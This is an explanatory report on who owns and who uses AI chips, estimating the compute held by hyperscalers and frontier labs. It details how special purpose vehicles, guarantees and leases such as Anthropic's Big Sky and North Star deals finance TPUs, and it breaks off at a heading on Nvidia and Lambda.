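# AI chips owned by one company and used by another: control, accountability and disclosure

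## Who owns AI chips and who uses them

The companies that develop the most capable AI models need very large numbers of specialised chips, and some own few of the chips they use. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of theirs from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to the research organisation Epoch AI (2026). Other developers belong to a parent company that owns chips, and a few lease chips from companies that investors set up to buy them. Each arrangement divides powers that one company would hold if it owned the chips it used, including the power to stop a model from running.

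### Chips, operations and gigawatts

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor for training and running AI models. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs are the most common kind. Google designs the tensor processing unit (TPU), and Amazon designs Trainium. A single chip can cost tens of thousands of dollars (Epoch AI, *Topic Overview*, 2026). "Compute" is the capacity that accelerators supply. Laboratories use it for research, training (the long calculation that sets a model's internal numbers) and inference (running the finished model to answer requests).

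The smallest unit of compute is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is a single piece of arithmetic such as one multiplication. Nvidia's H100 chip has a rated peak of 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format that suits AI work. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) takes that figure as a yardstick for all other chips:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (the chip's peak 8-bit rate ÷ the H100's peak 8-bit rate)

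Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents, or H100e. Amazon's Trainium2 performs about 1,299 trillion operations per second and counts as roughly two-thirds of an H100e.

These figures come from specification sheets. Chips also differ in memory, data transfer speed and software maturity, and Epoch AI considers the conversion most accurate for training. It can be far off for inference. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, compared the world's chips on "agentic" work, in which a model carries out long tasks with a great deal of text in memory. Capacity for this work grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. According to the Russian-language report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), one Nvidia GB300 equals eight H200s on this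 measure, a much wider gap than their peak speeds suggest. The report adds that the GB300 reached only about half its calculated throughput in a check with a real model, so this measure is approximate too.

Companies rarely publish chip counts, and the best public evidence is often electrical power. OpenAI reported 0.2 gigawatts (GW, billions of watts) of capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that 1.9 GW would supply about 1.5 million average American homes. Gigawatt figures can be ambiguous, because a whole data centre draws roughly twice the power of the chips inside it, and companies do not always state which they mean. The amount of compute per gigawatt also varies by chip. Epoch AI assumes 754 H100 equivalents (H100e) per megawatt for Trainium2 and 977 for a typical mix of Nvidia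 chips and TPUs.

### The rights that ownership bundles together

Someone who owns a machine outright can keep it, run it, decide what it does and sell it. Contracts can give each of these rights to a different company. Suppose an investment company borrows money, buys 10,000 AI chips and leases them to a laboratory for five years at a fixed rent. A data-centre developer houses the chips, and its staff power, cool and repair them. The chipmaker has promised the lenders that it will cover part of their loss if the laboratory stops paying rent.

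| Right | What it consists of | Who holds it in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Legal title | Being the owner in law, with the power to sell or pledge the chips | Investment company |
| Possession | Having the machines in one's keeping | Data-centre developer |
| Operation | Powering, maintaining and administering the machines | Data-centre developer |
| Use | Running models and other programs on them | Laboratory |
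| Priority | Deciding which work goes first when capacity is short | Laboratory |
| Gains and losses | Profiting or losing as the market value of compute changes | Laboratory while it pays the fixed rent; investors, lenders and chipmaker if it defaults |
| Residual value | Keeping what the chips fetch when the lease ends | Investment company |

The investment company legally owns the chips but has no say over what they compute as long as the rent is paid. The developer has no claim to the chips but is physically able to turn them off. A different contract could change any part of this arrangement. For example, the developer might hire a separate firm to operate the machines, or the lease might let the laboratory buy the chips when it ends.

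In ordinary cloud business, the company whose model runs on a chip does not always have priority over how the chip is used. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own hardware to serve its own customers. OpenAI received 20% of that revenue until the two companies renegotiated in April 2026, and now receives none. Anthropic's cloud partners also serve Claude to their customers, but Anthropic pays for the computing and books all the revenue. In both cases, the laboratory may be unable to move the chips to research. Epoch AI estimates that counting or excluding such chips can change its figure for a laboratory's compute by 10 to 25%.

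### Four ways for a laboratory to get chips

An AI laboratory can own the chips it uses. Elon Musk's xAI owned most of its compute, which was in the Colossus data centres near Memphis, Tennessee. According to Epoch AI, xAI was the only major stand-alone AI developer to do so before the rocket company SpaceX acquired it. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs have a similar arrangement, but their parent companies own the chips and decide how many each laboratory gets. Even a sole owner may have pledged its chips to lenders as collateral.

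Most stand-alone AI laboratories buy cloud service instead of chips. The cloud company runs the machines and sells access to them, usually under contracts of several years for a customer as large as OpenAI. People in the industry call this "buying" compute, but the customer does not acquire any chips. Cloud partners own almost all the capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use.

A third possibility is to lease a defined block of capacity, or an entire site, from another operator. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, and part of Colossus 2 from SpaceX, for $1.25 billion a month according to Epoch AI. SpaceX's own AI laboratory, now called SpaceXAI, competes with Anthropic. Google has agreed to rent 110,000 GPUs from SpaceX starting in October 2026. Such leases can be hard to distinguish from cloud service. For example, Amazon sells Anthropic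 cloud capacity, but Anthropic is probably the only or main user of Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana, which held about 700,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025.

A laboratory can also lease chips from an investment vehicle, a company set up to borrow money, buy accelerators and rent them out. The asset manager Apollo announced $35 billion in June for AI XPV, a vehicle that serves Anthropic (Apollo, 2026). Valor Compute Infrastructure, a fund that leases Nvidia chips to xAI, has the same basic form. Another company can provide the building. For the capacity that Apollo is financing, Anthropic leases data-centre infrastructure from the developer Fluidstack, according to Mint's *Broadcom Teams Up With Apollo and Blackstone on AI Infrastructure Push*.

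### How much the largest owners hold

No public register lists the owners of AI chips, so Epoch AI estimates ownership from sales. It converts chipmakers' revenue into numbers of chips, then divides the chips among buyers using company statements, analysts' estimates and capital spending figures. Nvidia, for example, said that its five largest cloud and internet customers accounted for slightly over half of its data-centre revenue in the quarter to January 2026, but the split among the five comes from outside analysts. To show the uncertainty, Epoch AI runs the calculation many times with inputs drawn from plausible ranges and reports the 5th to 95th percentile range of the results.

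Epoch AI estimates that five American hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google held about 5 million H100 equivalents (H100e), roughly a quarter of the world total. Its TPUs made up almost 4 million of that, with an interval of 3.1 to 4.5 million, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies held just over 5% of the world total, excluding smuggled chips, which a separate estimate puts at 300,000 to 1.6 million H100e.

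AI computing hubs are also concentrated when counted by operator. GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren't* cites an Oxford University report that counts 87 hubs run by American companies, about two-thirds of the world total, 39 run by Chinese companies and six run by European companies.

The 71% figure uses a loose definition of ownership. Epoch AI informally assigns chips to whichever company it judges to control them, and advises against using the numbers to work out a company's assets. Chips that a laboratory rents from a cloud company count as the cloud company's. Chips partly owned by outside investors, through a joint venture or a special purpose vehicle, may still count as the technology company's. For example, Colossus 2 had outside investors among its owners, but Epoch AI credited all of it to xAI for simplicity, so xAI's standing as the one laboratory with its own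 chips depends partly on this convention. Epoch AI also credited every TPU to Google, and plans to revisit that choice now that Broadcom, which makes TPUs with Google, is to sell them to outside customers such as Anthropic.

### How much the leading laboratories use

In September 2026, Epoch AI published estimates of AI chip use, covering research, training and inference. Their latest comparison of all five laboratories is for the end of 2025.

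| Laboratory | Compute in use, December 2025 (median, H100e) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

"Use" here means chips available to a laboratory, including any that are temporarily idle. The quality of the evidence varies considerably across the five rows. For OpenAI, the researchers started from the company's own figure of 1.9 GW and assumed that its chips matched Nvidia's sales mix. As a check, they divided OpenAI's reported 2025 cloud spending of $16.3 billion by market prices per chip-hour and got 1.64 million H100e, close to the figure in the table. The estimate for SpaceXAI is also fairly firm because SpaceX has published chip counts for Colossus,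 although the Epoch AI methodology page gives a slightly higher median of 635,000.

Anthropic's number is less well supported. It is based on a power capacity of 1.4 GW, a figure from a memo that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for its investors. That would be about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, but Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was about 42% of OpenAI's. Cheaper chips or rapid growth late in the year could explain the gap.

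Estimating Google DeepMind's computing power requires dividing up its parent company's chips. Google owned about 4.98 million H100e, of which perhaps 69%, or 3.42 million, was running. Google has said that about half of its machine-learning compute serves its cloud business. Epoch AI assumes that DeepMind's models and research use 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the internal half, or 46% of the running total (1.58 million H100e). The 35% and 57% figures are largely guesswork, as the researchers acknowledge, and so is the split at Meta between the laboratory and the systems that recommend posts and advertisements. The order of OpenAI and DeepMind in the table could easily be wrong.

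The medians add up to about 6.1 million H100e. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million by then, but chips take time to install. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the number in operation at 16 million if the delay is one quarter and 12 million if it is two. Its more tentative estimates from May are that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's working AI compute, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30%. The five laboratories combined probably used less than half.

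These figures go out of date quickly. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. Leases also shift computing power between companies. By mid-2026 SpaceX had about 1.4 million H100e in Colossus, but its own laboratory could use only around 1.1 million because Anthropic had leased most of the rest.

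### Why policy researchers care about compute

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that hardware is an unusually good point for overseeing AI. Large-scale training is hard to hide because it needs thousands of chips in a data centre with a heavy power supply. Chips are physical objects that can be withheld, whereas data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy. Computing power is also easy to measure, and a handful of companies dominate the key steps in making the chips.

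The paper argues that these properties could let policymakers see who is developing advanced AI, steer compute towards beneficial uses, and enforce rules. Its examples include compulsory reports from cloud providers and developers on large training runs, an international chip registry, and controls that would require several parties to consent before a risky training run begins. The contributors disagree about which of these would be desirable. They also warn of dangers including threats to privacy, leaks of commercial secrets and too much power for whoever controls the chips. Compute is also an imperfect proxy for risk, since better algorithms reduce the amount needed for a given capability and some small, specialised models may be dangerous. For these reasons, Sastry and colleagues would exempt small-scale computing.

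To restrict or measure the use of AI chips, a regulator needs to reach someone who can withhold them and someone who has access to data on their use. When one hyperscaler owns the chips, runs them and sells the service, the regulator can go to that company for both. In the example of the 10,000 accelerators, a registry of legal owners would lead the regulator to the investment company, which may know nothing about the work done on its chips. A duty on operators to report, or to check who their customers are, would reach the data-centre developer. Only a duty on the user would reach the laboratory directly. Satellite photographs would not identify the user either, since Colossus 1 would look much the same before and after Anthropic began using it. Apollo and its partners intend their platform to support more than 20 GW of capacity by 2028, over ten times what OpenAI reported for the end of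 2025. If they come close, a list of the five hyperscalers will be a much poorer guide to who controls the world's AI chips than it was in 2025.

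## How a chip-owning investment vehicle works

The investment vehicles that lease chips to laboratories are typically special purpose vehicles (SPVs), which are companies created for a single transaction. They use the rent to repay their loans. The best-documented example is AI XPV, which the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone and the chip designer Broadcom set up to buy Google's TPUs for Anthropic. AI XPV is the name of both a programme meant to serve several laboratories and the vehicle that made the programme's first purchase. Participants called that purchase "Big Sky", according to The Paypers' *Apollo and Blackstone close USD 35 bln Anthropic chip deal*.

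### From a signed lease to running chips

The deal begins with Anthropic's promise to pay rent, because investors lend against that promise. Anthropic agreed to lease racks of TPUs (cabinets that hold the chips and their networking equipment) for five years. On 8 June 2026, Broadcom arranged for an "investor partner" to take over the agreements to buy the racks and the matching leases. Broadcom disclosed this in a quarterly report that calls the tenant only "a customer". The newsletter writer capefearadvisors identified the customer as Anthropic in *Anthropic, the financing before the filing* by comparing the report with Broadcom's other filings and the public announcements.

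Lenders committed $34.5 billion, which most announcements round up to $35 billion. According to 董's *标杆“芯片融资”交易*, Atlas SP Partners, Apollo's structured-loan business, added $800 million of equity, which made it the vehicle's owner in practice. The vehicle therefore has about $35.3 billion to spend. Some press reports give slightly different figures because they were published before the deal closed. For example, *Apollo and Blackstone shop a $36bn debt deal* (The Next Web, 2026) put the debt at $36 billion and Broadcom's guarantee at $31 billion.

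The vehicle receives this money in stages. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes about 16 draws over a little more than a year, with around $24 billion paid out by summer 2027. An average draw would be about $2.2 billion. Each draw pays for racks as they arrive, so the vehicle's debt stays roughly in line with the equipment that lenders could sell after a default. The vehicle also avoids paying full interest on money it cannot use yet. The Paypers reported that some prospective investors turned the deal down because delayed draws can reduce their returns.

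The racks go to five data centres in New York, Texas, Louisiana and Indiana. Other companies own the buildings, and Google supports the lease payments at all of them, according to Business Standard's *Google helps secure $35 billion funding for Anthropic data centres*. Anthropic pays rent to the vehicle, which passes the money on to its lenders as interest and repayments. If Anthropic pays for the whole term and the rent covers all the debt, the vehicle will be left with used TPUs and no loans. The proceeds from selling the TPUs would then belong to Atlas SP, unless the lease gives someone else a right to the chips.

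### Three tranches and a backstop

The $34.5 billion of debt has three tranches, or slices with different terms and places in the order of repayment. Equity comes last.

| Layer | Amount | Return | Known buyers | Broadcom's support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury yields | Banks | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Institutions including Athene, Apollo's insurance business | Yes |
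| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | Not public | No |
| Equity | $0.8 billion | Whatever remains | Atlas SP | No |

A1 and A2 are senior debt and B is junior debt, so if the vehicle runs short of money, holders of A1 and A2 collect before holders of B. Quartz (2026) reported that investors other than Apollo and Blackstone took about half of the loan.

Accounts differ on what the B investors paid. 董, citing Bloomberg, reports that they paid full price. The Paypers, citing the Financial Times, reports that they paid between 98 and 99 cents on the dollar, depending on how much each investor committed. At 98 cents, $4.5 billion of notes would bring in $4.41 billion, close to the $4.4 billion given in a later press account of the deal. If the investors bought at a discount, they earn somewhat more than the stated 8.5%.

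Broadcom's guarantee, or backstop, covers A1 and A2. If Anthropic misses its rent for a set period, the vehicle sells the chips and uses the proceeds to repay the senior lenders. If the sale brings in too little, Broadcom makes up the difference, according to 董. Broadcom can also take over the lease, in which case it would owe the rent. Meta had earlier given lenders similar protection in the financing of its Hyperion data centre in Louisiana, and the bonds traded at about the level of Meta's own debt. Unlike Meta, which was supporting its own project, Broadcom is supporting a customer.

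Broadcom puts its maximum exposure at $29 billion, although the senior tranches total $30 billion. Epoch AI treats the $29 billion as the most Broadcom could have to pay, while 董 and Quartz both describe a promise to cover the senior lenders' shortfall in full. These accounts may be compatible. Broadcom's exposure rises as racks arrive and falls as Anthropic pays, so early rent may repay some senior debt before the last racks arrive. In that case, the senior debt outstanding would never reach $30 billion.

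The interest rates give a rough idea of the backstop's value. B pays 2.75 percentage points more than A2, which comes to $660 million a year on $24 billion. Epoch AI calls this gap an upper bound on the backstop's value, because A2 investors also get paid before B investors.

### How much rent the debt requires

The parties have not published the rent for this deal, but the terms of the debt allow an estimate. The one below rests on these assumptions:

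- The vehicle draws all $34.5 billion on the first day.
- Anthropic makes five equal payments, one at the end of each year.
- Treasury yields are 4%, so A1 pays 5%.
- The rent repays all the debt, with no help from selling the racks.
- Fees, taxes and any profit for Atlas SP are zero.

The standard formula for a loan with equal payments gives the yearly amount for each tranche, where r is the interest rate:

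yearly payment = amount borrowed × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)⁻⁵)

A1 requires $1.39 billion a year, A2 $5.66 billion and B $1.14 billion. The total is about $8.2 billion a year, or $40.9 billion over five years, of which $6.4 billion is interest. The Financial Times estimates that $35 billion buys roughly a million TPUs, according to The Decoder's *Google moves billions in Anthropic chip risk off its balance sheet*. At that price, the rent would be about $8,200 per chip per year, or 93 cents an hour around the clock. The rent covers only the hardware, and Anthropic pays Fluidstack separately for data-centre space and related operating services.

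If Treasury yields were 5% instead of 4%, the yearly rent would rise by only about $40 million. The value of the used racks matters much more. 董 describes the debt as relying mainly on rent, with the chips' residual value as a further source of repayment. If lenders were willing to wait for $7 billion, about a fifth of the purchase price, from a sale at the end, the rent could fall to about $6.9 billion a year.

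The rent payments will also start small. An average draw of $2.2 billion adds about $0.5 billion to the yearly rent, and the full amount is due only when all the racks are in place. Broadcom refers to "5-year terms", in the plural, which suggests that each batch of racks has its own term. If so, Anthropic will be paying some of the rent into 2032.

### Who loses money after a default

Suppose Anthropic stops paying just after the last racks arrive, when the vehicle owes the full $34.5 billion. The vehicle sells the racks, and Broadcom covers any shortfall on the senior debt. The table compares sales at $10 billion and $32 billion. The calculation excludes sale costs, unpaid interest and anything the lenders might recover from Anthropic.

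| Party | Money at stake | Loss if the racks sell for $10 billion | Loss if the racks sell for $32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 and A2 lenders | $30 billion | None | None |
| Broadcom | Up to $29 billion | $20 billion | None |
| B lenders | $4.5 billion | $4.5 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Atlas SP (equity) | $0.8 billion | $0.8 billion | $0.8 billion |
| Total | | $25.3 billion | $3.3 billion |

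At the low price, the senior lenders get $10 billion from the sale and $20 billion from Broadcom. At the high price, the sale repays them in full and leaves $2 billion for the B lenders. Broadcom loses money only if the racks sell for less than $30 billion, and by then the B lenders and Atlas SP have lost everything. The senior lenders could lose money only if Broadcom could not pay, or if the racks sold for less than $1 billion and the $29 billion turned out to be a hard limit.

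The risk falls with each year of rent paid. After two yearly payments on the schedule above, the vehicle would owe $19.0 billion of senior debt and $21.9 billion in all. Broadcom would then pay nothing if the racks sold for at least 54% of their original price, and the B lenders would lose nothing if they sold for at least 62%. After four years, those thresholds would be 19% and 22%. The risk therefore depends largely on whether TPUs lose value faster than Anthropic pays down the debt. capefearadvisors notes that no filing by any of the parties includes an estimate of what the chips would sell for.

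The chips' resale price would depend on why Anthropic defaulted. If Anthropic lost its customers to a rival, demand for computing might still be strong, and another laboratory might want a million working TPUs. But if Anthropic failed because demand for AI had collapsed, many companies would be trying to sell chips at the same time, and Broadcom would be paying on its guarantee just as its own sales fell. TPUs may also have fewer potential buyers than Nvidia's chips, since Google built them for its own data centres and only recently began selling them to other companies.

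### A chip maker as part-owner

Valor Compute Infrastructure (VCI) is a fund that leases Nvidia chips to xAI. It bought $5.4 billion of data-centre equipment, including Nvidia's GB200 systems, and Apollo arranged $3.5 billion of the money. A subsidiary of xAI rents the equipment under a triple-net lease, so the subsidiary pays for upkeep, insurance and taxes as well as rent. Nvidia, which makes the chips, is also an investor in the fund.

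VCI's $5.4 billion chip purchase has closed. It is easy to confuse with a larger plan that Bloomberg reported in October 2025, in which xAI would raise about $20 billion in equity and debt for a vehicle that would buy Nvidia chips and rent them to xAI. Adding the two amounts, or treating the $20 billion as already spent on chips, would overstate what VCI is known to own.

The two vehicles seem to protect their lenders in different ways. Apollo's $3.5 billion covers 65% of the VCI purchase. If all of that is debt and the other $1.9 billion is equity, a sale at the start could still repay the lenders in full after the equipment had lost about a third of its value. AI XPV's equity is only about 2% of the total, so it offers little such protection, and the senior lenders rely on Broadcom instead.

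Buying a share of the owner and guaranteeing the owner's debt are very different commitments for the chip maker. A shareholder pays cash at the start and can lose only that amount, but it is among the first to lose money if the chips drop in value. It may profit if they hold their value, and its shares may give it some say in how the fund operates. A guarantor pays nothing at the start and may never pay anything, but its possible loss is far larger. Broadcom's maximum possible loss of $29 billion is more than five times the total price of the VCI purchase.

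A default by Anthropic would also affect Nvidia and Broadcom differently. Nvidia's stake in VCI would lose value, but being a shareholder does not by itself oblige Nvidia to put in more money. Broadcom would have to either take over the lease or cover the senior lenders' losses after a sale. As guarantor, it therefore has some power over what happens to the racks, but only after Anthropic defaults.

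Both arrangements help the chip maker sell more chips, but they also expose it to the falling value of chips it has already sold. In an ordinary sale, the buyer bears that risk. Nvidia and Broadcom design new chips every year or two, and each generation tends to make the previous one cheaper.

Nvidia is also reported to have a leasing scheme with a residual-value guarantee, a term that can refer to two different promises. One kind, like Broadcom's, takes effect when the tenant stops paying. The other applies at the end of an ordinary lease, even if the tenant has made every payment. Suppose an investor buys $10 billion of chips and recovers $7 billion of the price through rent, and the chip maker guarantees that the chips will still be worth $3 billion when the lease ends. If they sell for $1 billion, the chip maker pays the investor $2 billion.

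A guarantee of this second kind would let laboratories sign shorter leases or pay lower rent, since the rent would not have to cover the full price of the chips. In the AI XPV estimate, a guaranteed $7 billion at the end would save Anthropic about $1.2 billion a year. The chip maker would take on the risk that its hardware becomes obsolete. Nvidia probably understands that risk better than any lender, because it decides when to release newer chips.

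### Project North Star and the other follow-on deals

In April 2026, before Big Sky closed, Anthropic (2026) announced an agreement with Google and Broadcom for "multiple gigawatts" of TPU capacity starting in 2027. Broadcom's share is about 3.5 GW. By the autumn Broadcom was looking for money to pay for the hardware. According to The Next Web's *Broadcom seeks more than $60bn in debt to fund AI chips*, Bloomberg's sources described talks about a package of more than $60 billion, possibly up to $100 billion, for Anthropic and other companies.

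Anthropic's financing package is called Project North Star. Mint's *Anthropic offers Blackstone double-digit yield in chip-financing deal*, citing the Financial Times, described it as a $60 billion package for about 1.5 GW of TPUs. Broadcom would guarantee $42 billion of senior debt, and another $18 billion of junior debt would depend on Anthropic's lease payments. Blackstone's funds would buy half of the junior debt at 10% interest, plus fees and a discount. Big Sky's junior lenders had accepted 8.5% four months earlier. Similarly rated companies were paying about 7% in the public bond market.

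The lenders announced a slightly larger deal on 26 October. Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026) describes committed financing of $63 billion for a new SPV, with deliveries of chips and networking equipment starting in 2027. The three banks are arranging the senior loans, and Broadcom is providing "residual value support" for an equal amount. The announcement does not give the size of each part, but two people familiar with the deal told Reuters that the senior part was about $43.5 billion, according to Khaleej Times' *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion* (2026). That would leave about $19.5 billion for the junior part.

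Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, spent almost two months trying to borrow more than $40 billion from banks, some of which grew more nervous in the final weeks. He spoke to the banks' leaders on the last weekend before the announcement, agreed to higher interest rates and gave them further assurances about the guarantee. ServerNews' *Broadcom договорилась с банками о кредитах на $63 млрд* attributes this account to the Wall Street Journal.

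The banks also carry a risk while they wait for the chips. They plan to sell about $22 billion of the debt as investment-grade bonds after the chips arrive later in 2027, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026). They have promised to limit the interest rate that the borrower pays. If market rates rise well above that limit, buyers will want a lower price for the bonds, and the banks will have to sell at a loss or keep the loans. Part of the Big Sky debt had also proved hard to sell to other investors, which can leave the original lenders holding more debt than they wanted.

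Separately from North Star, Broadcom has agreed to lend Anthropic itself up to $42 billion through notes that can convert into Anthropic shares, or to name another company to provide the money. *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, a Reuters report carried by KSL, cites the prospectus for Anthropic's planned sale of shares to the public. The notes could pay for about a third of a $125.2 billion commitment to lease TPU capacity for five years. In North Star, the SPV is the borrower and Broadcom only guarantees part of the debt. If Anthropic used the notes to pay its rent, Broadcom would support the same chips both as a lender to the tenant and as a guarantor to the owner's lenders.

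The total value of Anthropic's leases with Broadcom is less clear. The Daily Upside's *Broadcom Emerges as Anthropic IPO’s Big Winner* puts the five-year equipment leases that Anthropic had already signed at $161 billion. That may include Big Sky, which would explain most of the difference from $125.2 billion, but the article gives no breakdown. Forkast claims that Anthropic's vehicles have $71 billion of chip-lease debt and mentions a $36 billion follow-on. Big Sky was first reported at $36 billion, so the $71 billion total may count the same deal twice.

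| Arrangement | Size | Status by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| VCI's purchase for xAI | $5.4 billion | Closed |
| Larger xAI chip vehicle reported in 2025 | About $20 billion | Reported plan; the known VCI purchase is $5.4 billion |
| Big Sky, AI XPV's first purchase | $34.5 billion of debt | Closed in June 2026, with draws continuing into 2027 |
| Project North Star | $63 billion | Lenders committed in October 2026; no public sign of closing or a first draw |
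| Broadcom's convertible notes | Up to $42 billion | Agreed; Anthropic expected to issue none before its public share sale |
| Nvidia's leasing scheme | Not established | Reported |

North Star will not pay for everything in the April agreement. If the final package still covers 1.5 GW, it works out at about $42 billion per gigawatt. At that price, the agreement's full 3.5 GW would cost around $147 billion, so Anthropic and Broadcom would need further deals of similar size or another source of money.

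### Why the parties use a separate company

Anthropic could not easily have borrowed $35 billion in its own name. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reports that the company had no credit rating and that banks would not lend it so much. The rating agency KBRA rated Anthropic in June 2026, but one notch below investment grade, the level that many cautious investors require. Its revenue was also very new. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's annualised revenue was below $9 billion when it announced a $50 billion infrastructure plan in November 2025, and more than $47 billion by May 2026. Fast growth helps a borrower, but lenders can learn little from it about how the company would cope with a bad year.

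Google and Broadcom could have bought the hardware and leased it to Anthropic, but people who spoke to the Financial Times said that neither wanted to. Google was already spending record amounts on its own infrastructure, and Broadcom did not want to tie up its capital in chips that it resells. A special-purpose vehicle (SPV) is a separate company that owns the chips and carries the loans, and Broadcom contributes a promise instead of cash. Accounting rules determine what each company has to report. capefearadvisors sees the arrangement as a response to the amount of money needed rather than an attempt to hide debt.

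The lenders want regular payments from a borrower they can understand. An insurer such as Athene owes money to its customers for decades, so it looks for high-quality debt with predictable income to match. A five-year lease provides a schedule of payments, and the SPV has little other business. The lease, racks and loans are all in the SPV, so Broadcom can define when its guarantee begins and lenders can see who gets paid first. The guarantee gives A1 and A2 an investment-grade rating even though the tenant does not have one.

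Putting the chips in an SPV makes the lenders' risk easier to price, but they still depend on Anthropic, since the vehicle has no other tenant. Broadcom wrote in an April filing that use of the capacity was "dependent on Anthropic's continued commercial success", according to capefearadvisors. Investors in Big Sky had to judge that risk without an early look at the accounts Anthropic was preparing for its public share sale, according to The Paypers.

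Epoch AI concluded in August that a shortage of finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of AI computing. The strongest evidence was the B tranche, whose investors lent $4.5 billion with no guarantee from Broadcom. North Star partly supports this conclusion, because lenders committed almost twice as much a few months later. But its junior debt was more expensive, its banks needed reassurance, and Broadcom again had to guarantee at least about two-thirds of the total. Investors have been willing to lend on Anthropic's credit alone for a minority of the cost, at a higher price in the second deal.

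Broadcom's ability to keep giving guarantees may therefore matter as much as the supply of loans. The credit-rating agency Moody's considers Broadcom one of the strongest large technology companies, but warned that the risk would grow if it made several such deals in a short time, Khaleej Times reported. The guarantees of $29 billion for Big Sky and about $43.5 billion for North Star total about $72.5 billion, almost seven times the $10.5 billion of cash that Broadcom's operations generated in the quarter to May 2026. The two guarantees should not peak at the same time, and any sale of racks would reduce the amount Broadcom would have to pay.

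Apollo and its partners are aiming for 20 GW. At Big Sky's price of roughly $35 billion per gigawatt, the hardware would cost about $700 billion, and guarantees in the same proportion would total around $600 billion before any repayments. Broadcom probably could not guarantee that much. Reaching 20 GW with vehicles like this one would require lenders to rely on the laboratories' own credit for a much larger share of the debt, or other companies to join Broadcom as guarantors.

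## Chains of owners, landlords and resellers

A vehicle such as AI XPV can buy chips but has no buildings, power supply or technicians. Other companies provide those, and some of them rent from someone else. Anthropic has signed dozens of contracts with former cryptocurrency miners, data-centre start-ups, chipmakers and large technology companies, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom’s most vital resource*. People who know the company's plans told the newspaper that Anthropic expects more than 3.5 GW of computing power in 2026 and aims to double that in 2027.

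The former miners matter because they already control sites with large electricity connections. Most of them cannot borrow billions of dollars cheaply on their own credit, so a richer company often promises to pay the rent if the tenant fails, or becomes the tenant itself.

### Anthropic at the Fluidstack sites

Four developers are behind the five data centres that will house Anthropic's leased TPUs. TeraWulf is developing two, at Lake Mariner near Buffalo, New York, and at Abernathy, Texas. The others are being developed by Cipher Digital near Colorado City, Texas, by Hut 8 in St. Francisville, Louisiana, and by a joint venture of Next Frontier and Fluidstack in Sullivan County, Indiana. These companies sold more than $15 billion of bonds in about nine months to pay for construction, according to *Google's backstops underpin $45 billion chip deal for Anthropic*, a Bloomberg report carried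 by The Straits Times. The article gives the value of the chip deal in Singapore dollars.

Each developer has a lease with Fluidstack, the neocloud, and Fluidstack has a separate agreement with Anthropic. The bondholders therefore depend on rent from Fluidstack, a much smaller company than those that usually rent whole data centres. Google has promised to repay the bondholders if Fluidstack defaults or goes bankrupt. John Yovanovic of MetLife Investment Management told Bloomberg that, with most issuers of this kind, investors are in effect taking the credit risk of the largest technology companies.

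The Straits Times reports that Google's support starts only when the data centre is operational and Fluidstack's lease has begun. If a developer runs out of money during construction, the bondholders cannot collect from Google.

In August 2025, TeraWulf announced ten-year agreements with Fluidstack for Lake Mariner, where TeraWulf had mined bitcoin. The agreements covered just over 360 megawatts of computing equipment and about $6.7 billion in rent. Google agreed to back $3.2 billion of Fluidstack's obligations in return for warrants, which are rights to buy shares, that could bring its stake in TeraWulf to about 14%. In October 2025, a TeraWulf subsidiary, WULF Compute, sold $3.2 billion of bonds to pay for the buildings.

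Google's promise equals the original amount of the bonds but covers less than half of the rent. If Fluidstack failed in the first years of the lease, the bondholders would be well protected, but TeraWulf's shareholders would need a new tenant to recover the rest of the income they expected.

Anthropic pays for the building separately from its rent for the TPUs. It pays Fluidstack, Fluidstack pays rent to TeraWulf's subsidiary, and the subsidiary repays the bondholders. Epoch AI finds that both financings have the same structure, with Google's role in financing the building matching Broadcom's in financing the chips.

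The effect of the guarantees would depend on which tenant failed. If Fluidstack went bankrupt while Anthropic was healthy, Google would have to support the building debt, but Anthropic would still owe rent on the chips and would need someone to run them. If Anthropic failed, Fluidstack would lose the customer whose payments cover its own rent, and it might default as well. Google and Broadcom could then both have to pay. Google would also lose money as a shareholder, since it agreed in spring 2026 to invest $10 billion in Anthropic.

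### Nvidia as tenant in the Lambda contract

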